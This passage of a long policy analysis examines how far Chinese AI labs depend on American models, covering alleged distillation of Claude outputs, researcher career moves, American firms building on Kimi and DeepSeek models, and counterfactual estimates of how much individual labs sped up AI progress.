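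Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July until it released K3 two weeks later. The first three days could have been enough to collect a useful amount. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba's campaign that spring, about 640,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot would have collected 1.9 million before Anthropic switched Fable off. It would then have had about five weeks to filter and train on them before releasing K3.

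The order of K3's training makes a large effect from Fable unlikely. By June it was too late for Fable's answers to influence pretraining. SFT comes before the long RL stage, so adding the answers there would have meant repeating much of the RL that followed. Moonshot could more easily have added some during the final polishing, where they might have improved K3's style or a few skills. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models.

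Anthropic's safeguards would have reduced the effect further. When they detect a request on certain topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026) lists distillation among those topics. A distiller they detected would therefore have collected many answers from Opus.

Xian's joke responds to a claim that Kratsios did not make, that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable. Moonshot is much more likely to have distilled earlier Claude models, which the joke does not address. In February, five months before K3 came out, Anthropic accused Moonshot of 3.4 million exchanges with those models. Moonshot would have had ample time to use the answers in SFT, so K3 may have benefited from Claude even if it gained nothing from Fable.

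### Skills that American models withhold

K3's weakness at hacking may come from the models it learned from. Moonshot's model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models, although it did much better on general tests. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and long tasks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

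This would explain the results, but so would other causes. Writing a working attack on a browser takes a long series of steps, and training a model to do it takes specialised tasks and a lot of computing power. A Chinese lab's model would be weak at this for the same reasons even if the lab had never used Claude. Caution is a less likely cause, since K3 helped the testers with attacks without refusing.

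The Decoder's suggestion doesn't fit the history of the gap well. American safeguards have become stricter, and Anthropic calls Fable's substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. If Chinese labs depended on American models' answers for hacking skills, they should have fallen further behind. Instead, the UK AI Security Institute found that open models' lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026. K3's most likely teacher models are also older Claude models, whose weaker safeguards would have blocked less.

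Biology and chemistry, which Fable's safeguards also cover, offer a better test. If K3 is much weaker at the blocked parts of those subjects than at neighbouring topics of similar difficulty, distillation is a good explanation, because a shortage of chips would affect both about equally.

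## Researchers trained in the United States

A lab that distils Claude can learn from the model's outputs, but it doesn't find out how Anthropic trained it. An engineer who leaves Anthropic or OpenAI for a Chinese company knows part of how their former employer trains its models. Few such moves are on public record, and the best known were to ByteDance and Tencent after DeepSeek had released R1. Many more Chinese researchers have studied at American universities, though most of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers seem to have trained only in China.

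### What a researcher can bring

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers omit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls this "tacit knowledge" in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, and her example is the skill of spotting the most useful research questions.

A researcher who knows which ideas fail can save a new employer a lot of money. Suppose a lab has 40 ideas for improving its training recipe, of which four work, and testing each one takes 1,000 chips for a week. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed for V3, each test costs $336,000. If a new employee knows from a previous job that 25 of the ideas fail, the lab saves $8.4 million, more than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. This knowledge is worth most to a lab that is short of chips, because it saves computing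 power.

Researchers who change jobs can't take a model's weights with them unless they steal the files. An outsider can also steal from a company without any employee leaving. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology.

Experience at an American lab also becomes less useful as time passes or when a researcher moves to different hardware. Someone who left in 2019 never trained a reasoning model there, and someone who trained models on Google's chips would have to relearn part of the job on Nvidia's. Large labs also divide up the work, so few employees know all of it. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including some in marketing and design.

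Epoch AI doubts that staff moves, gossip and copying together could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. It also notes that know-how spreads among companies in the same region, which probably helps the rich labs in the San Francisco Bay Area most.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) is the most detailed study of one Chinese lab's staff. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers up to early 2025 in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records authors' institutions. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

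| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some time | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |

In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had held it for only one year. Most of those who had been in the United States later returned to China, including six of the nine who had stayed longest.

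The update lists no institutions for 85 authors, who are probably young. In 2025 the ten authors without listed institutions had published an average of only 4.4 papers each. If all 85 have studied and worked only in China, the share of authors with purely Chinese careers rises to 65% and the share with American experience falls to 22%.

Errors in the catalogue probably inflate the American share too. Many Chinese researchers have identical names in the Latin alphabet, so a program can easily merge two people's careers. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, Amgen, FuelCell Energy and Boston Children's Hospital, where researchers are unlikely to have learned to train language models. The same data list 15 authors as still at American institutions in 2025. Even Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is recorded as moving back and forth between the two countries, although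 he studied at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund in China.

The Economist checked R1's core contributors and found that none had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston list American affiliations for three of them: Daya Guo at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Qihao Zhu at Carnegie Mellon and Zhihong Shao at the University of Michigan. Both findings can be right if these were research visits, but some of the affiliations may belong to other people.

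OpenAlex can also miss the experience that matters most here, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish relatively few papers. Two years at either company without a publication would not appear in the catalogue. The 2025 list contains one affiliation with Google and none with OpenAI or Anthropic. It could be missing one or two people who worked at those two companies, but probably not a large group, because the press follows departures from them closely.

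Hoover concludes that American universities train researchers who then leave, and that China now produces frontier researchers who never spend time in the United States. The data support the second conclusion more strongly. DeepSeek's staff trained in China were not all beginners. The median author in the 2025 study had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 report, though merged career records may have raised DeepSeek's figure.

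### Who goes to the United States and who stays

Other studies count researchers across the whole field by tracing people who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, first traced the 675 people who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers from 2019, then repeated the study for 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

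In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a larger count of the 2025 authors, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors through the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

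| Conference year | Count by | Work in China | Work in the US | China-educated authors who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Paulson Institute | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | Paulson Institute | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| 2025 | Carnegie | 41% | 34% | 69% |

"China-educated" here means with a first degree from a Chinese university. The 69% comes from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese account of Ma's findings. The 58% for 2022 is The Economist's figure. The two counts for 2025 are close, though they used different samples.

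Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and studied or worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The study defines institutions as American by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working at an American institution.

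The Economist's figures, which seem to show more people returning, cover a different group from Sheehan and Zhuang's. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28% were back in China in 2025, compared with 12% in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were established in 2019, while The Economist's sample includes those who graduated later, from universities in any foreign country. Younger graduates do seem more willing to leave the United States. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that more than 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates.

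The larger change is that fewer Chinese students leave China in the first place. The Economist found that three-fifths of the 2025 authors continued their studies in China after their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang attribute this to visa restrictions, suspicion of Chinese researchers and the greater number of good jobs in China.

American labs still pay most staff more than Chinese labs do. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Top specialists in China can now earn 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

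NeurIPS papers are a poor guide to who works at frontier labs. The Economist notes that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while much of the best American talent works in labs that keep their results secret. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 count, but Peking University and Tsinghua University had overtaken it by 2025, perhaps partly because Google was publishing less. The counts measure how many good researchers each country can draw on, and by that measure China no longer needs graduates of American universities to staff its labs.

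### Careers that crossed from one side to the other

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, is the best-known returnee. He studied at Tsinghua and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, about two years faster than usual. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he had interned at Google and Meta and that Apple wanted to hire him, but he went back to China to start a company. His former supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled him saying that he would always regret not trying.

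Yang returned a year before OpenAI released GPT-3 and two years before Anthropic was founded, so he trained at an American university and, briefly, at Google and Meta. (Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot, but they don't mention a job at an American lab in between.) His work there was largely public. With colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google, he published Transformer-XL in 2019, a method that lets a language model use longer stretches of text. Moonshot's first Kimi chatbot later specialised in long documents.

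Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he led work on machine translation and later contributed to Gemini. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance to lead research in its Seed unit, which develops the company's large models. He would know which approaches Google tried and dropped over those years, and he has the authority to act on that knowledge at ByteDance.

Yao Shunyu is the clearest case of a researcher moving from OpenAI to a Chinese developer. After a doctorate at Princeton, Yao worked on AI agents at OpenAI from 2024, left for Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist that December. Even in this case, it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed to what Yao brought to Tencent. Yao's best-known method, ReAct, has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Yao published it with Princeton and Google colleagues in 2022, so Tencent could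 have used it without hiring anyone.

A different Yao Shunyu worked at Anthropic. Metz and Tan report that this Yao left in 2025, partly because executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. They quote Yao as writing, "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements." Yao went to Google, not to a Chinese company.

Wu reached ByteDance at about the time DeepSeek released R1, and Yao joined Tencent after Moonshot had released Kimi K2, so neither can have brought Google's or OpenAI's methods to DeepSeek or Moonshot in time for those models. Their hiring could matter for later models, because researchers also carry know-how between Chinese companies. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed unit within a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who now heads Tencent's work on models that handle images as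 well as text. If Wu's team had learned something useful from Google's experience, some of it could have reached Tencent this way.

Researchers can also contribute without leaving their universities. Songlin Yang of MIT co-wrote Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* paper, but the design Yang brought was already public.

### University training and frontier-lab experience

Having researchers educated at Carnegie Mellon or MIT makes a Chinese lab dependent on American science, but not on OpenAI or Anthropic. If neither company had existed, Yang Zhilin could have earned the same doctorate and founded a company in the same city, though investors might have been less eager to fund it without ChatGPT. His education therefore doesn't disqualify Moonshot as a baseline for judging either company. Employing someone who had worked at the company being judged would weaken the comparison, especially if that person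 had been senior and had left recently enough to know its current methods.

Researchers educated entirely in China may still depend on American releases. R1's core contributors could read American papers, and DeepSeek's researchers saw o1's results on the day OpenAI published them. Studies of DeepSeek show only that the company didn't need to recruit from American labs to get its methods.

American labs depend heavily on researchers who trained in China. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it introduced its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were born in China, according to Metz and Tan. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 GPT-5 contributors it examined had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States.

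Some of these researchers' ideas are used throughout the field. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and then worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues developed ResNet. ResNet introduced the method of adding each layer's output to a running total, which made very deep networks trainable and is still used in most transformers. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. American companies can also train researchers in China, as Microsoft's laboratory did, which is easy to miss when careers are classed as either Chinese or American.

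OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore slow Chinese labs by hiring people who would otherwise work there. If the two companies had never existed, many of their Chinese staff would probably have joined Google or Meta, but some would have gone home. This hiring counteracts the help that Chinese labs get from American papers, demonstrations and model outputs, and so reduces d, the extra months those labs would need without American releases. Nobody has measured the effect, but it could well be larger than that of the few known moves in the other direction, since 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed at American institutions and only ten went to Chinese ones.

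## What American developers take from Chinese models

American labs employ many researchers who trained in China, and in 2026 several American companies also built new models on Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing "goes both ways". The developers in the table below mostly built on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi models.

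| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | What the developer took | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor | March | Weights of Kimi K2.5 | After users asked |
| SWE-1.7 | Cognition | July | Weights of Kimi K2.7 | At launch |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July | Outputs of Kimi K2.5 and other open models, and DeepSeek-V3's expert design | At launch |
| Harvey Tenet | Harvey | August | Weights of Kimi K3 | By Harvey |
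| SWE-2 | Cognition | September | Weights of Kimi K3 | At launch |
| SWE-2.1 | Cognition | November | Weights of Kimi K3 | At launch |

### Coding models built on Kimi

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. After it released Composer 2, users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks, an American hosting firm, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor has since named K2.5 as the base and thanked the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush).

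The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's K2.5. Cursor compared possible base models on their coding knowledge, their speed and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It then continued K2.5's pretraining, mostly on code, and applied reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions. On a private test drawn from its engineers' work, K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and GPT-5.4 (63.9%). The gain was smaller on public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, compared with the 73.0% Moonshot had reported for K2.5.

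A Cursor executive said that Moonshot's K2.5 base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. Composer 2.5 starts from the same weights, and Cursor puts its own share at 85%. These figures understate Moonshot's contribution because, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for V3, they leave out earlier experiments. Cursor's RL also needed a base that could already program fairly well. Cursor may not need Moonshot's base for much longer, because it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business.

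Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built on three Chinese and American base models in quick succession, and its results allow a rough comparison of how much the base model and the later training each contribute. FrontierCode is Cognition's own test of whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project, and Terminal-Bench is a public test.

| Finished model | Base model | Test | Base score (%) | Finished score (%) |
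|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| SWE-2 Flash | Inkling-Small | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9 | 20.0 |

Moonshot had already put K2.7 through a lot of RL before Cognition built SWE-1.7 on it. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026) presents the large gain from Cognition's further RL as evidence against a ceiling on what such training can add. But Moonshot released K3 about a week after SWE-1.7 came out, and the unmodified K3 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode. Cognition then switched to K3, and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that Cognition's RL added five to six points on many benchmarks, so most of SWE-2's ability came from Moonshot.

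Cognition reports in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) that it trained its November model "with pure reinforcement learning on Kimi K3" and that the model scores 80% on ExploitBench, where K3 itself had scored 32% in July. Cognition may have run the test differently, but SWE-2.1 also scored 27.3% on another hacking test, more than double SWE-2's 12.1%. K3's pretraining evidently did not prevent it from becoming a strong hacker. That favours the view that Moonshot had given K3 too little reinforcement learning of the right kind, and counts against the suggestion that K3 was weak because Claude's safeguards had withheld the answers it would have learned from.

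SWE-2.1 scores 41.3% on Cognition's own test, FrontierCode 2.0, which is twice Kimi K3.1's score. But on Terminal-Bench 4.1 it scores 50.0%, below K3.1's 59.7%.

### Inkling and a "fully American" model

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, pretrained its first model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. It then began the later stages of training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". This is the same kind of distillation that Chinese labs are accused of, except that Thinking Machines had permission and announced it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported it the same day.

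The company gives no token count, but says that this stage used a small fraction of the computing power and that most of the rest went into RL, with over 30 million attempts. The scores are consistent with this. Inkling matches K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam (29.7% against 29.4%) and beats it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (63.8% against 51.3%), so it must have learned much of its skill at long tasks from something other than K2.5's answers. Lambert and Millidge also describe distilled data as a starting point for RL.

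In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) presented "a fully American coding model" built on Inkling-Small, the smaller version of Inkling. American companies made the weights, but Inkling-Small probably learned from Kimi K2.5's answers too, because Thinking Machines used a similar recipe for both sizes and gave them the same later training. Both also use a mixture-of-experts design that Thinking Machines says largely follows DeepSeek-V3.

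SWE-2 Flash is nevertheless good evidence that American developers can do without Chinese weights. With a tenth of SWE-2's parameters, it matches SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0 (24.0% against 23.8%) and comes within about seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It trails by more on DeepSWE, another coding test, scoring 60.1% against 73.0%. Cognition added a midtraining stage that SWE-2 did not have, so part of the result is due to the training recipe rather than the base model.

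American developers have had few good American open models to build on. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) found that open models had a lot of room for improvement, especially Western ones. In its later comparison, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 6.2% on that test and Inkling-Small scored 3.2%. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, with well under half as many parameters as Meta's model, scored 14.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3%.

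### Chinese methods in American models

Thinking Machines modeled the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers in Inkling on DeepSeek's V3. Each layer has 256 experts and two shared ones, and balances the load with an adjustable bias on each expert, as V3 does, instead of the older training penalty. Inkling uses six experts per token, while V3 uses eight. The company did not copy the rest of V3. Inkling's attention heads share keys and values, as in Google's earlier method. It encodes position without RoPE because Thinking Machines found that an older American technique handled long texts better.

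Cursor inherited latent attention along with K2.5's weights and designed its training software around it. Latent attention stores a short vector in place of full keys and values. When Cursor splits a long text across several chips, each chip needs keys and values from the others. The chips exchange only the short vectors and rebuild the keys and values locally, so they send less data. Cursor also worked with the firm Colfax to add support to Flash Attention 4, a public software library, for the dimensions that DeepSeek's attention uses, so any developer who uses the library now benefits.

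For RL, Cursor started from GRPO, DeepSeek's method of scoring several attempts at a problem against one another, and removed two parts of it. The first was an adjustment for the length of an attempt, which introduced a bias. The second was division by the standard deviation, which can exaggerate small differences in reward. Suppose four attempts at a programming task all work, but one has slightly worse style, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The mean is 0.9975 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so standard GRPO gives the last attempt an advantage of −0.0075 / 0.0043, or about −1.73. That is as large in magnitude as the advantage of a single correct attempt among three wrong ones, so the model would learn as much from a trivial flaw in style as from solving the problem. Without the division, the advantage is −0.0075 and the flaw has little effect.

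DeepSeek's contribution to Cursor's method is real but modest. After Cursor's changes, the part of GRPO that remains is mainly the comparison of each attempt with the group's average. Cursor also cites a 2024 paper by Ahmadian and colleagues that revived REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, for language models. Cursor could probably have developed a similar method from that paper if DeepSeek had never published GRPO.

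Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows whether those companies use any of these methods, because a training algorithm leaves no visible trace in the finished product. Even Cursor's use of a complete Chinese model came to light only because a name was accidentally left visible. American companies that publish weights sometimes disclose little too. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in Thinking Machines' training data documentation. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they come mostly from companies that had little reason to hide them.

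### Permission to learn from a model

American developers were generally allowed to use the Chinese models as they did. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot says it released the weights so that others could explore, refine and deploy the model. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows developers to train other models on R1's outputs. Open licences can have conditions, such as Moonshot's requirement that very large commercial products using Kimi K2 display the model's name.

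OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the outputs of GPT or Claude to develop competing models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines therefore had a legal way to learn from a Chinese model but not from the best American ones. This difference depends on whether a model is open or closed, not on its country of origin. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Inkling have permissive licences, while Alibaba keeps some of its largest models closed.

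Open weights also give a developer more to learn from, because an American company that runs Kimi on its own machines can see token probabilities that Claude's customers can't. Anthropic could count exchanges because Chinese labs sent their requests to its servers, but no such logs exist for American use of downloaded Chinese models. Comparing the two countries' known borrowing by volume would therefore be misleading.

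Sequoia describes a loop in which capabilities pass from American frontier models to Chinese open models through alleged unauthorised distillation, and then lawfully to American startups. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling may have learned something from Claude that Thinking Machines could not have taken directly. Sequoia suggests that frontier labs sell training rights to verified companies, perhaps for models somewhat behind the frontier. Sequoia invests in startups that would benefit, though its argument does not depend on that.

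American developers could also lose access to new Chinese models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. Companies could keep using the weights they already have, so their products would still work but gradually fall behind.

### Popularity and originality

Many American customers also use Chinese models as they are. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Mozilla, which runs the Firefox browser, switched to K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch. It also reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is moving to Chinese models to cut costs. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace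 for AI models. The legal AI firm Harvey instead built its first in-house model on K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026).

These examples can exaggerate how widely American developers use Chinese models. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic often buy directly from those companies. Interest also varies widely between Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as gpt-oss had at the same age. The longer-term trend is clear, however. Sequoia cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

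Popularity is weak evidence of originality, since a cheap copy of Claude with downloadable weights would also find many users. American developers' technical choices are better evidence, and they show that Chinese labs add something of their own. Thinking Machines chose DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design over Google's older ones. Cursor rewrote its software to suit DeepSeek's latent attention. Cognition's experience with K3 shows that an American company could quickly build a strong model on Moonshot's base.

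None of this shows that Chinese labs would have got as far without American releases. A lab can improve on what it borrowed, and DeepSeek's expert design is a revision of Google's. Thinking Machines took that design from DeepSeek, and Cognition inherited it in SWE-2 Flash, so even the model that Cognition calls fully American contains an idea that went from the United States to China and back. It is therefore hard to tell how far either country's labs would have got without the other's, at least among companies that build on open models. The public record contains too little to show how much OpenAI and Anthropic have taken from Chinese labs.

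## Whether Chinese progress can serve as a baseline for OpenAI and Anthropic

Chinese and American developers borrow from each other, but evaluating the claim that others would build powerful AI anyway still requires estimating how many months later someone else would have matched a given lab if it had never built its models. The date when a Chinese lab reached the same level is only a starting point for that estimate, and for Anthropic it often can't serve even as a starting point.

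### The calculation for one lab

Suppose an American lab, X, reaches some level of capability, a Chinese lab matches it seven months later, and no other lab is close. If the Chinese lab learned nothing from X, then X brought the capability forward by seven months. If the Chinese lab used X's papers and its model's answers, and would have needed six more months without them, X brought the capability forward by 13 months. If it would have needed 18 more months, X brought it forward by 25 months. The observed lag is seven months in all three cases, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't show which case is true.

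For recent releases, the evidence favours the smaller figures. Without OpenAI's o1, a model like DeepSeek's R1 would more likely have come months than years later, and distillation probably saves Chinese labs no more than about half a year. But each of these estimates covers the loss of only one release or channel. Chinese labs that had missed every American release since GPT-3 would have had to develop several generations of methods themselves, and 18 months could easily be too low an estimate. So d, the extra time they would need, depends on how much American AI work they are assumed to have gone without.

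It also matters whether X never built its model or built it and kept it private. Chinese labs can't train on a private model's answers, and if X keeps quiet, the model gives them no proof that the goal is reachable. X's own staff would still have the capability on the original date. That may satisfy someone who worries about China catching up, but it won't satisfy someone who worries about what the model might do inside X.

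### One lab and all American labs

If a second American lab, Y, independently reaches the level three months after X, then without X the capability would arrive three months later, from Y, whether Chinese labs would have needed seven, 13 or 25 months. The table shows how many months later the capability would arrive if some of the labs had never existed.

| Missing | First to get there instead | If Chinese labs are independent | If they need 6 more months | If they need 18 more months |
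|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, in a world that never had Y | Chinese lab | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| X | Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y | Chinese lab | 7 | 13 | 25 |

Removing X alone delays progress by three months and removing Y alone causes no delay, but removing both delays it by seven to 25 months. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that it changed little by itself, even though the two together changed a lot.

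*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single company's precautions would have saved the worker, so each company can argue that its own conduct made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway. A founder deciding whether to start an AI company can reasonably ask what one more company would change, but a government deciding whether to restrain the whole industry should consider the companies' joint effect.

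Y is rarely independent of X either. If Y learned from X and would have needed two more months without it, X's effect rises from three months to five. Competition from X can also speed Y up, as Amodei concedes when he says that a leading company accelerates the field. But if X had never existed, some of its staff would have worked for Y, and Y would have moved faster.

Anthropic's nearest rivals are American, and in late October 2026 OpenAI's best model was only one point behind Claude on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI and Google would still exist without Anthropic, so Anthropic's direct effect on timing is probably between a few weeks and a few months. China's lag is of almost no use in estimating that effect.

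Chinese release dates matter for OpenAI's o1 because Chinese labs were the first rivals to follow it. But every rival had seen o1's results by then, so none of their release dates shows when a reasoning model would have appeared without OpenAI.

### Anthropic's forecast and its justification

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic predicts that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, closed Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and curbed distillation. Chinese labs would then achieve in 2029 or 2030 what American labs achieve in 2028. If the lag is now about seven months, Anthropic's prediction implies that these workarounds together shorten it by five to 17 months.

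This isn't an estimate of d, because it mixes chips with model outputs and assumes that American labs keep demonstrating new abilities for Chinese labs to aim at. In Anthropic's own forecast, though, "coming regardless" means that powerful AI would still come to China, one or two years later. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make their models safer. On these figures, the delay that Anthropic treats as too short to justify staying out of the race is about as long as the delay its chief executive now wants.

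Anthropic can reply that the calculation gives a date but leaves out who gets there first. If all the American labs disappeared, a Chinese lab would probably be the first to reach the level, and Anthropic thinks that would be worse than reaching it a year or two early. This position is coherent, but it is an argument about who should lead, and it doesn't depend on the claim that building the models made little difference to the date.

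Amodei also thinks that extra time would have been nearly useless in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. If so, bringing AI forward by six months in 2023 did little harm at the time. But the field is probably still some months ahead of where it would otherwise have been in 2026, when Amodei thinks extra time is valuable.

Anthropic's statements about chips are harder to reconcile with its statements about distillation. It says that without export controls China would have had all the ingredients for AI as good as America's or better. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", specifically on making enough of its own AI chips. If only a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back, they have little need for American models and d is close to zero. But if distillation matters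 as much as Anthropic says, they also lack something else. Both claims can be true only if the American ideas and answers that keep reaching Chinese labs are the reason they lack only chips.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions seven assumptions in the *2028* paper. His most persuasive argument is about timing. Amodei had earlier predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything for 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now says 2028. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly; electricity took decades to transform armies. If AI spreads like that, a lead of a few months is worth little, so bringing a capability forward by a few months also does little harm. AI research may be an exception, since a lab can use its own model at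 once. Amodei says AI's role in building its successors has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026.

Ding says little about whether Chinese labs depend on distillation, objecting instead that broad measures against it could hurt American developers and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain because of its own record on pirated books.

### Whether Chinese labs would slow down too

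If Chinese progress depends on American releases, slowing the American frontier should slow China as well. The essay *America First* draws this inference but calls it speculation and admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that the Chinese won't pause, but that concerns what China's government would want, whereas the critics are asking how fast its labs could go if American releases slowed.

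If American labs stopped all progress for a year while Chinese labs, seven months behind, continued, the Chinese labs would keep their full speed at least until they caught up. This holds however dependent they are on American releases, because everything they need to learn from until then is already public. The table measures distance in months of progress at the speed before the pause.

| Chinese labs | Speed for the first 7 months | Speed after catching up | Position after 12 months |
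|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Full | Full | 5 months ahead |
| Partly dependent | Full | Half | 2.5 months ahead |
| Wholly dependent | Full | None | Level |

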